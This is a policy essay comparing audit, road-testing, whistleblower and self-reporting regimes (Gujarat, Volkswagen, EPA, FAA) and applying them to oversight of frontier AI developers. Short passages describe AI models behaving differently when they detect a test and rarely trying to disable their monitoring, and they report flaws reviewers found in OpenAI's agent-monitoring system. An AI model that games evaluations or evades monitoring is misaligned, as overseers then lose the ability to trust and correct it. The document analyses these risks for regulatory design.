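The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not simply from hiring more honest people.

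Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. This result is less certain than the one on honesty. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

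Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because only they faced much risk of punishment. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10% of the time when it found a factory at less than 1.5 times a limit, but more than 70% of the time when it found one above ten times the limit. A higher chance of discovery will not change a firm's behaviour much if the regulator does nothing about what it finds.

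Factories could still get around the new system. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its cleaning equipment just for the day. About 30% of factories filed no audit in a given year, possibly including some of the dirtiest. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The researchers also could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, rechecks and bonuses, though reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began.

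The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues very tentatively put its benefits at $7,300 per factory. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, the board approved similar rules for the whole state in 2012 but didn't put them into effect until January 2015.

### Audits of AI developers

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies agreed to have an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can leave it.

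*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law. Each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year, which seems similar to Gujarat's old system. The audited company hired the auditor directly in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of.

A government could copy the Gujarat reform by charging developers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and paying a second team to repeat some of their tests. It would have to adapt the details because few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. The auditors would also need months to understand a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings like this. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government staff might do the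 work faster and more independently than a new private industry.

The scope of the audits is a harder problem. Gujarat's auditors compared their readings with limits set by the state. Under OpenAI's plan, according to Khan, auditors would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. An honest auditor would have to pass a company that followed its framework, even if the framework promised very little. Khan recommends that companies also file an unredacted report with a regulator, which could then see what the public version left out.

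### Europe's on-road emissions tests

European car makers had a different way to defeat inspections, since their cars could meet emissions limits in the laboratory but exceed them on the road. The OECD's *Real-world vehicle emissions* found that the European limit on NOx fell by four-fifths between the Euro 1 and Euro 5 standards, while real emissions barely changed.

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU began testing new diesel models on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Portable equipment attached to the exhaust measures emissions as the car drives in traffic, without the published pattern of speeds that Volkswagen's software had recognised. Regulators started in January 2016 by only recording the results, according to ICCT (2016), the research organisation that had commissioned the road tests of Volkswagen's cars.

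The binding limits that followed let cars emit more on the road than the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. From September 2017, a new model could emit up to 2.1 times that limit, or 168 milligrams, and from January 2020 up to 1.5 times, or 120 milligrams. Bienkowska, the EU commissioner responsible, defended these figures in *Bienkowska replies to EMIS Questions*. She argued that driving conditions vary from trip to trip, and that 168 milligrams was less than half of the 400 that diesel cars then emitted on average.

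The first tolerance was looser than it had to be. According to EUbusiness, the European Court of Auditors noted in 2019 that the original proposal was 128 milligrams and could have cut emissions further. But the rules did make explicit how far cars were from the laboratory limit, and they set dates for narrowing the gap.

Real emissions then fell sharply. TU Dresden (2025) analysed roadside sensor measurements from across Europe between 2013 and 2023, and concluded that on-road testing had finally brought diesel cars' NOx into line with requirements. Estimates of the fall range from about 60% to 86%. Most of the newer diesels measured in Edinburgh and Glasgow still emitted more than the laboratory limit, which the tolerance partly allowed.

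Testing cars on the road probably explains much of the improvement, because two decades of tighter laboratory limits had done very little to reduce emissions in everyday driving. However, cars were not randomly assigned to the new test, and the scandal itself may have frightened manufacturers into improving them.

Manufacturers pay for the tests their new models need, and the European Court of Auditors warned that carmakers might find new ways to adapt their cars to these tests. For example, a car could meet the emissions limit at the temperatures and altitudes the test covers but pollute more outside those ranges. Roadside sensors are harder to cheat because a driver can hardly tell when one is sampling the car, as Down To Earth's *No new diesel cars meet EU NOx emission standards* explains. However, someone other than the manufacturer has to pay for such checks, and the auditors expected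 high costs to limit independent testing.

An AI model can also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. The nearest equivalent of a roadside sensor would be an outside inspector who reads a random sample of what the model does in ordinary use. The developer would not choose the sample, and there would be no test for the model to detect.

Sampling works well for exhaust because a dirty car pollutes nearly all the time, but a dangerous model may misbehave very rarely. If it tries to disable its monitoring once in 10,000 tasks, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of including an example. The inspector would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance, and would have to protect the privacy of the customers whose work was in the sample. Sampling would also not show whether the developer had secured the model's weights.

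### Employees who report violations

Audits and road tests rarely show what managers knew, but employees may already know it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases exposed by someone other than the company's management, employees exposed 17%, while journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%. Auditors and the SEC, whose job was to protect investors, exposed 10% and 7%.

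Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their duties.

Financial rewards seem to have made employees much more likely to expose fraud. The False Claims Act lets someone who exposes fraud against the US government keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Health care companies depend heavily on government payments, so their employees are often eligible. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. This comparison is observational, and health care frauds may be easier for staff to notice, but the difference is consistent with rewards having an effect.

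In the earlier example of 50 employees who knew about a violation, a reward that raised each person's chance of reporting it from 1% to 3% would raise the chance of at least one report from 39% to 78%. The increase would be smaller if employees copied one another, as Volkswagen's apparently did.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work is assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it does not reward them. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues, or use contracts to stop them from reporting. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers legal violations but was not written for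 AI risks.

The ban on silencing contracts addresses a tactic that OpenAI used until 2024, when it stopped asking departing staff to sign agreements that put their shares in the company at risk if they criticised it. Under the ban, a developer could still limit bad news to a few trusted people, but the rest of the company would then find it harder to fix the problem.

A whistleblower reward set as a share of the penalty would be a weak incentive under SB 53. The largest fine for one violation is $1 million, so even a 30% share would be $300,000, less than many senior AI researchers earn in a year. In the earlier example of a developer with $70 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine was $2.1 billion, and a 15% share would be $315 million. That much money would persuade many people to report a violation, but it could also tempt someone to wait while the violation and the fine grew.

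Some AI employees may already be eligible for a reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so an employee who proved that it had misled investors about a safety failure might qualify.

Whistleblower rewards cannot expose a violation that nobody inside the company has noticed. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally trained on their models' reasoning, and staff could not report it until someone found the errors.

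### Evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within a company and can look for problems that its staff have missed. METR has experimented the most with embedding evaluators. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess each developer as a whole instead of one model at a time, which matters because a company may use its most capable models internally long before it sells them.

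METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the first pilot, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies could redact the results, but METR stated that the report noted every redaction important to its conclusions.

Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building.

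The reviewers found several weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The findings apply to the system as it stood on 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary in October. The company could redact sensitive details, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed, although they could in some earlier evaluations. Unlike readers of METR's first report, readers of the October summary therefore could not tell whether something important was missing. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the reviewers never intended the pilot to give the public a full picture. They said they expected more openness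 in future.

Two people found these weaknesses in three weeks, which is good evidence that outsiders with enough access can discover problems that aren't in the public record. It isn't evidence of how much they would find at a company that wanted to deceive them. Such a company could steer evaluators away from certain projects or staff, and evaluators who are always escorted can't easily look around on their own. The Straits Times notes that companies also worry evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, which is an honest reason for some of the same restrictions.

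Embedded evaluators also depend on developers to invite them in. METR, a non-profit, does not need developers' fees as Gujarat's auditors needed the factories' money, but it does need access, which an evaluator known for harsh reports could lose. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has let METR review internal data and interview staff, but either company could reverse its decision.

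### Testing with the power to block a model

In his November essay, Dario Amodei proposed making such access a legal duty. WPXI reports that he wants "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or third parties they license, and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. Developers would have to assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security before training it or using it internally. Regulators could block its training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risks unacceptable. Mathur reports that Amodei prefers a law to promises because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well.

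OpenAI's June plan would also require the government to test models before release, but the testers could not stop a release. If they missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead without their results. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to finish tests on time. A developer could exploit the deadline by submitting several complicated models at once.

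The agency in OpenAI's plan is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests some models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and realised they were wrong only after more analysis. With a shorter deadline, they might have stopped at their first conclusion.

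If regulators can block a model's release, developers have more reason both to comply and to cheat. Under OpenAI's plan, a company that fails a test faces some embarrassment but can still release its model, so it would gain little from hiding the failure. Under Amodei's plan, the same failure could cost it months of sales. Regulators would therefore need tests that the company can't choose, rehearse or interpret for itself.

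### Failing an audit when no method exists

An audit can show that a company has not met a requirement, but it doesn't give the company a way to meet it. Gujarat's factories could install filters or treat their waste water, and European car makers could fit working urea systems. Once they had to report honestly or pass a realistic test, some used the methods they had been avoiding. OpenAI could likewise repair many of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found, because these were ordinary engineering problems.

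No developer can yet protect its model weights from the most capable states. Even an excellent annual audit could only confirm that a determined intelligence service could steal them. That would keep the developer from pretending otherwise, but it would still have to halt, get an exemption or change its promise.

Auditors can still help a regulator choose among these options by finding out which safeguards are impossible. The road tests that exposed Volkswagen included a BMW that mostly complied, which was evidence that the standard could be met. An auditor who visited all five frontier developers could make a similar comparison. If one had built a safeguard that another called impossible, the second company would have to explain why it could not do the same. If none had built it, the claim of impossibility would be more believable, though all five might have just avoided the expense.

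For some requirements, the auditors lack a method too. Khan writes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards self-improving AI. OpenAI's plan would leave CAISI to develop one with the companies it tests. Until a method exists, even an auditor with full access may only be able to report that no one knows whether the model is safe. A regulator with the powers Amodei proposes could stop the model on that basis, but would have no test for when the developer could safely start again.

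## Rules that make disclosure cheaper than concealment

Better audits make hidden failures more likely to come out. A regulator can also lower the penalty for admitting a failure, which may help even where inspectors find little. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm reports its own violation when the penalty for reporting is lower than the penalty it can expect if it stays silent. US regulators have tried cutting fines for companies that report themselves, protecting pilots who report mistakes, and charging engine makers a fee for missing a standard. Anthropic has tried publishing risk reports that don't oblige it to stop.

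### Discounts for companies that report themselves

In the 1990s, the brewer Coors audited its plant in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines, although its regulators would not have known about the problem without the audit. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) uses this case to explain why a company might prefer not to audit itself.

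The EPA adopted its Audit Policy in 1995 to remove this fear. A civil penalty for breaking US environmental law generally has two parts, one based on the seriousness of the violation and one that takes back what the company saved by not complying. The EPA cancels the first part if the company meets nine conditions, which include finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, reporting it within 21 days, correcting it, usually within 60 days, and preventing it from happening again. The 21 days start when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing there may be a violation, so managers can't delay the deadline by refusing to read a report. If a company finds the violation by chance but meets the other conditions, the EPA reduces the first part by 75%. The EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that qualifies.

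A company that would have owed $600,000 for the seriousness of a violation and $400,000 for the money it saved by not complying still formally owes the $400,000 if it discloses the violation. But the EPA had tried to recover savings in fewer than 1% of more than 10,500 disclosures, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations*. This may be because most of the violations saved companies very little.

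Nearly 28,000 facilities used the policy between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures quoted by EHS Daily Advisor, but many of them disclosed minor violations. Pfaff and colleagues found that reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the violations companies disclosed in the policy's early years, compared with 17% of those the EPA found itself. In one EPA newsletter, 511 of 600 disclosed violations came from the telephone company GTE, which had not told local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. A missing form can matter a great deal to a fire crew, but the fines the EPA proposed before any discount also suggested that the self-reported violations were less serious. Over half of the more recent disclosures that Winston & Strawn describe still concerned a law on telling communities about hazardous chemicals.

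The evidence is better on what companies do after they report. From a sample of almost 20,000 facilities, Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, matched each of the 688 that had disclosed violations with facilities in the same industry that had the same recent record of inspections, violations and enforcement. Among facilities that had to publish their toxic releases, those that disclosed violations later had 20% fewer abnormal releases, such as leaks from ruptured tanks, than their matches.

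The improvement came from facilities with clean recent records, whose abnormal releases fell by 23%. Facilities with recent violations improved by 7%, which could be chance. Regulators seem to have noticed the difference, because they then inspected the disclosers with clean records 23% less often but did not relax their scrutiny of the others. Toffel and Short (2011) concluded in the published version that regulators were using self-reports to identify companies that policed themselves well.

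However, companies chose whether to disclose, so those that did may have been improving anyway. The facilities also supplied the release figures themselves, so some of the fall could reflect less careful reporting.

Toffel and Short note that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently given them more attention. Offering a reduced fine for disclosure therefore requires a credible threat of the full fine. Fish and Walkley (2026), in *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*, describe a December 2025 memo in which the EPA told enforcement staff to put compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement. If companies conclude that they are unlikely to be fined, a promise to reduce the fine is worth less to them.

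The Audit Policy also suits violations that a company can fix within 60 days. A developer that could not protect its model weights would miss that deadline. If it had discovered the weakness through a legally required test, its disclosure wouldn't count as voluntary either.

### Protected reports in aviation

Pilots and others in aviation can report mistakes to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to Midwest Flyer Magazine's *NASA ASRS Reports* (2021), the system followed an airliner's 1974 crash into a mountain, which revealed how little safety information different parts of the industry shared. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, but their warning never reached the pilots who hit it.

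The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the reporting programme itself but soon handed the reports to NASA, because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that licenses them and punishes them for breaking its rules. According to Air Facts Journal, NASA removes identities before it passes any information to the FAA. The FAA has bound itself not to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. The FAA states in *AC 00-46F* (2021) that there has been no breach of confidentiality while NASA has run the system.

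Pilots also have a selfish reason to file. By filing a report within 10 days, they can avoid a fine or licence suspension if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for instance from an air traffic controller, though the FAA can still record the violation. According to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, this protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, didn't involve a crime or an accident, and doesn't show that the pilot is unfit to fly. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years. NASA warns people not to send it reports of crimes or accidents, because it forwards those to the authorities with the names attached.

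AI developers could use a similar system for honest mistakes. An engineer who discovered that a scorer had received a model's reasoning during training could report it without fear, and other developers could check their own code for the same error. But removing names would protect people less than it does in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only about five frontier developers, so specialists could often guess which company a report described.

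These protections would not cover a true feasibility gap. A developer that knows it has missed a security deadline and carries on is acting deliberately, and the FAA does not excuse deliberate acts.

### Fees for missing a standard

The nonconformance penalties that Navistar used do cover deliberate shortfalls. Congress added them to the Clean Air Act in 1977 for makers of heavy vehicles and engines. The EPA estimates the cost of making an engine comply for a typical manufacturer and for one with costs near the top of the range. The fee is zero for an engine exactly at the standard and rises with emissions, steeply at first and then more gently. At the upper limit on emissions, it equals the high-cost manufacturer's cost of complying. A company therefore saves little or nothing by choosing to pay.

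The law also requires the EPA to raise the fee periodically, so that paying becomes less attractive. Under the agency's regulations, the yearly increase depends partly on how many engines incurred the fee the year before.

An upper limit on emissions is necessary because the EPA bases the fee on the cost of compliance, not on the harm from pollution. Without a limit, a company could sell an engine with no controls by paying roughly what the controls would have cost. The law forbids the EPA to certify an engine that misses the standard by more than the agency considers practicable, whatever the manufacturer offers to pay.

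Navistar's rivals had reason to doubt that the fee made competition fair. They had invested in selective catalytic reduction when nobody knew whether customers would accept it. Navistar had avoided that risk and could still advertise trucks that needed no urea. The EPA roughly doubled the maximum fee within eight months, which suggests that its first estimate was poor. For the roughly 13,000 engines Navistar expected to pay for, the difference came to about $24 million. A company that expects the regulator to set such fees too low has less reason to comply first next time.

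Only a few cases suggest that these fees lead to compliance. After October 2002, when its 1998 settlement required cleaner truck engines, Caterpillar paid penalties on noncompliant engines and replaced them with compliant ones over roughly the next two years. Navistar adopted selective catalytic reduction within six months of the interim rule, but it was also running out of credits and losing customers, so the fee may have had little to do with its decision.

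### Reporting a danger without an automatic halt

Under Anthropic's old safety framework, a finding that a model was too dangerous would have obliged the company to stop. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky explains that the old framework combined recommendations for the whole industry, assessments of Anthropic's own models, and pressure on staff to build safeguards. He tried to separate these in the new version, and thinks it will be easier to be honest in Risk Reports now that a frank conclusion doesn't have unreasonable consequences for the company.

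When METR introduced safety frameworks in 2023, it suggested that a developer might sometimes continue despite unacceptable danger if less careful rivals were doing so. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic has a milder duty under its new policy. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it did to alert the public and policymakers.

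Williams and Freund list several checks on these reports. Anthropic's staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted reports, employees can report violations of the policy anonymously, and an outside party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. These checks should make it harder to hide a finding, but none of the people involved can force the company to act on it.

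American aviation shows that an organisation can collect warnings without acting on them. On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 occasions since October 2021, about 13 a day, when airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there. According to FlightGlobal, Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "could have used any time". According to Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds*, 85 of the events were serious, but reviewers looked at near-collisions one at a time. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations as part of the accident's probable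 cause.

Some warnings may never have been recorded. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports testimony that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made a facility look bad. So a legal promise of protection may not be enough to get people to report problems if their boss dislikes the reports.

A rule can let work continue immediately after a finding and still attach some consequence to ignoring it. The FAA could have required a helicopter route to close whenever serious events exceeded a set monthly number, until a named official had reviewed the whole pattern and signed to reopen it. An AI regulator could require a written answer to every report of serious danger within 30 days, and withdraw the developer's permission to continue if no answer came. Under OpenAI's June proposal for testing before release, by contrast, the developer may go ahead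 if the government misses its deadline. An overworked agency would let dangerous models through under OpenAI's proposal and hold up safe ones under the 30-day rule.

### What AI law offers a company that reports itself

California's SB 53 does almost nothing to reward developers that admit a shortfall. A court can adjust a fine to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million, but the act does not promise a lower fine to a developer that comes forward. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which involve events such as injuries, a catastrophe or a model deceiving its developer, so a company that has only failed to build the security it promised may have nothing to report. It can also rewrite the promise before breaking it, which usually hurts it less than admitting the failure. The act does exempt incident reports from public records requests, so a company can tell the state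 about an incident without telling its competitors.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does not appear to reduce fines for developers that report their own violations. If a court treated an admitted shortfall as a first violation, the maximum fine for the next violation would triple, which gives developers some reason not to disclose shortfalls.

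The EU's AI Act makes more allowance for self-reporting, but not in the article that matters most to frontier developers. When national authorities set most of the Act's fines, Article 99 requires them to consider whether a company reported its own violation. Article 101, which governs fines for general-purpose models, does not mention self-reporting. It requires the Commission to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and what the provider promised under the Code of Practice.

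Article 93 is more promising. If the Commission is considering action against a provider over a systemic risk, the provider can offer to take specific measures, and the Commission may make that offer binding and close the matter. A developer could use this procedure to disclose a security gap and get a plan with deadlines for closing it, but the Commission might not accept the offer.

The Code of Practice mostly gives developers who act in good faith more time to comply. It allows late reports on a model, and the Commission said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing. That leniency ended in August 2026. None of these laws lets a developer buy a fixed period of permission on published terms, as Navistar could.

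### A rule for a missed security deadline

Suppose a new law requires developers to protect their most capable models to SL4 by 1 July 2028. SL4 is RAND's level for stopping most standard operations by leading state hackers. The developer from the earlier worked example, which has $70 billion in revenue, has reached SL3 and needs nine more months. The table shows how a rule could combine the four designs.

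| Part of the rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Filing | Within 21 days of any employee having good reason to expect a missed deadline, the developer files a list of missing controls, all relevant test results including failures, and a dated plan signed by a named executive |
| Protection for staff | No personal penalty for anyone who reports an honest mistake |
| Regulator's answer | A public decision within 30 days; without one, permission to continue lapses |
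| Interim safeguards | Full SL3, which outside inspectors check without warning; fewer copies of the weights; no training of a more capable model |
| Fee | $150 million for the first quarter, then $300 million, $450 million and $600 million |
| Expiry | 30 June 2029, with no power for the regulator to renew |
| Compulsory halt | At expiry, or earlier if someone steals the weights, if an interim safeguard fails and stays broken for 14 days, or if tests cannot rule out that the model could help someone cause mass deaths |
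| Penalty for hiding the gap | 10% of annual revenue, here $7 billion |

If rivals spend $150 million a quarter on the controls this developer lacks, the first fee payment cancels what the developer saves by being late. If a nine-month halt would cost $1.4 billion, or about $467 million a quarter, the fee stays below that quarterly cost for three quarters and exceeds it in the fourth. A developer that still had no solution by then would save money by halting before the rule forced it to.

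The developer would pay $900 million over nine months to continue openly. If it hid the gap and inspectors found out, it would pay $7 billion and also have to halt, so concealment would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery was below about 11%. That threshold would be 26% with the EU's current maximum fine of $2.1 billion and 64% with California's $1 million fine.

During the compulsory halt, the developer would have to stop both selling the model and using it internally, and move its weights to storage with no network connection, because thieves can steal a model even when no customer is using it.

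Lawmakers could still extend the expiry date, as Congress did for car makers and railways, and would be more likely to if every developer had missed the standard.

### When paying to continue is too dangerous

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile state steals the model during the nine months and uses it to cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, about eleven times the fee. The regulator could raise the fee to $10 billion, but the developer would then choose the $1.4 billion halt, so the fee would have the same effect as a ban.

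Fees work for truck exhaust because each engine adds only a little pollution, and a regulator can tolerate some dirty engines if most are clean. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), a standard work in environmental economics, explains that a fixed limit is safer than a fee if damage rises sharply beyond some point and the regulator is unsure what compliance costs companies, because a fee set slightly too low lets companies pass that point.

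The older schemes limit their leniency to some extent. The EPA's Audit Policy excludes violations that cause serious harm or may present an imminent and substantial danger, although the agency had refused relief on those grounds fewer than a dozen times by 2020. The FAA does not protect reports of accidents, and nonconformance penalties are available only up to an upper limit.

But an exclusion also removes the reward for reporting the most dangerous failures. If admitting the gap leads to a halt, the developer in the example would lose $1.4 billion by admitting it, and that amount plus a $7 billion penalty if it concealed the gap and was caught. It would conceal the gap if it put the chance of discovery below 17%. Frequent inspections might keep the chance above that level. For a halt costing $35 billion, however, the break-even chance would be 83%, and it is hard to imagine inspections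 that good. A regulator could reduce the loss from a halt by requiring proof of security before training starts, when the developer has spent less on the model and no customers depend on it.

Karnofsky would probably object that stopping one careful developer does little good if reckless ones continue. A law covering every developer in a country would partly address this objection, but it would not bind foreign competitors.

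A fee works best for requirements where each failure does limited harm and someone can measure the shortfall. Marking AI-generated content is a good candidate, since a regulator could test what share of a company's watermarks survive a standard set of edits and charge for each percentage point below the target. A regulator could also charge a daily fee for late model documentation. A fee could work for failures to erase personal data from a model too, if the company also had to block the false or private information in the meantime and compensate the people affected.

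Hard stops belong where a single failure could kill many people or be irreversible. They should apply to safeguards against helping to make biological weapons, isolation of agents that practise hacking, and protection of the weights of models with comparable abilities. Under the hypothetical rule, a developer may pay to continue with a less dangerous model at SL3, but not once tests can no longer rule out mass deaths.

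Neither a fee nor a halt works well for accidental training on a model's reasoning, because a fee can't undo the training and a company that hasn't noticed the error has nothing to halt. Protected reporting is more useful because it encourages staff to look for such errors. If a rule requires proof that a model has no harmful disposition, a regulator could not calculate a fee, since nobody can measure how far a developer falls short. The regulator would have to decide in advance whether a developer in Karnofsky's grey zone may continue.
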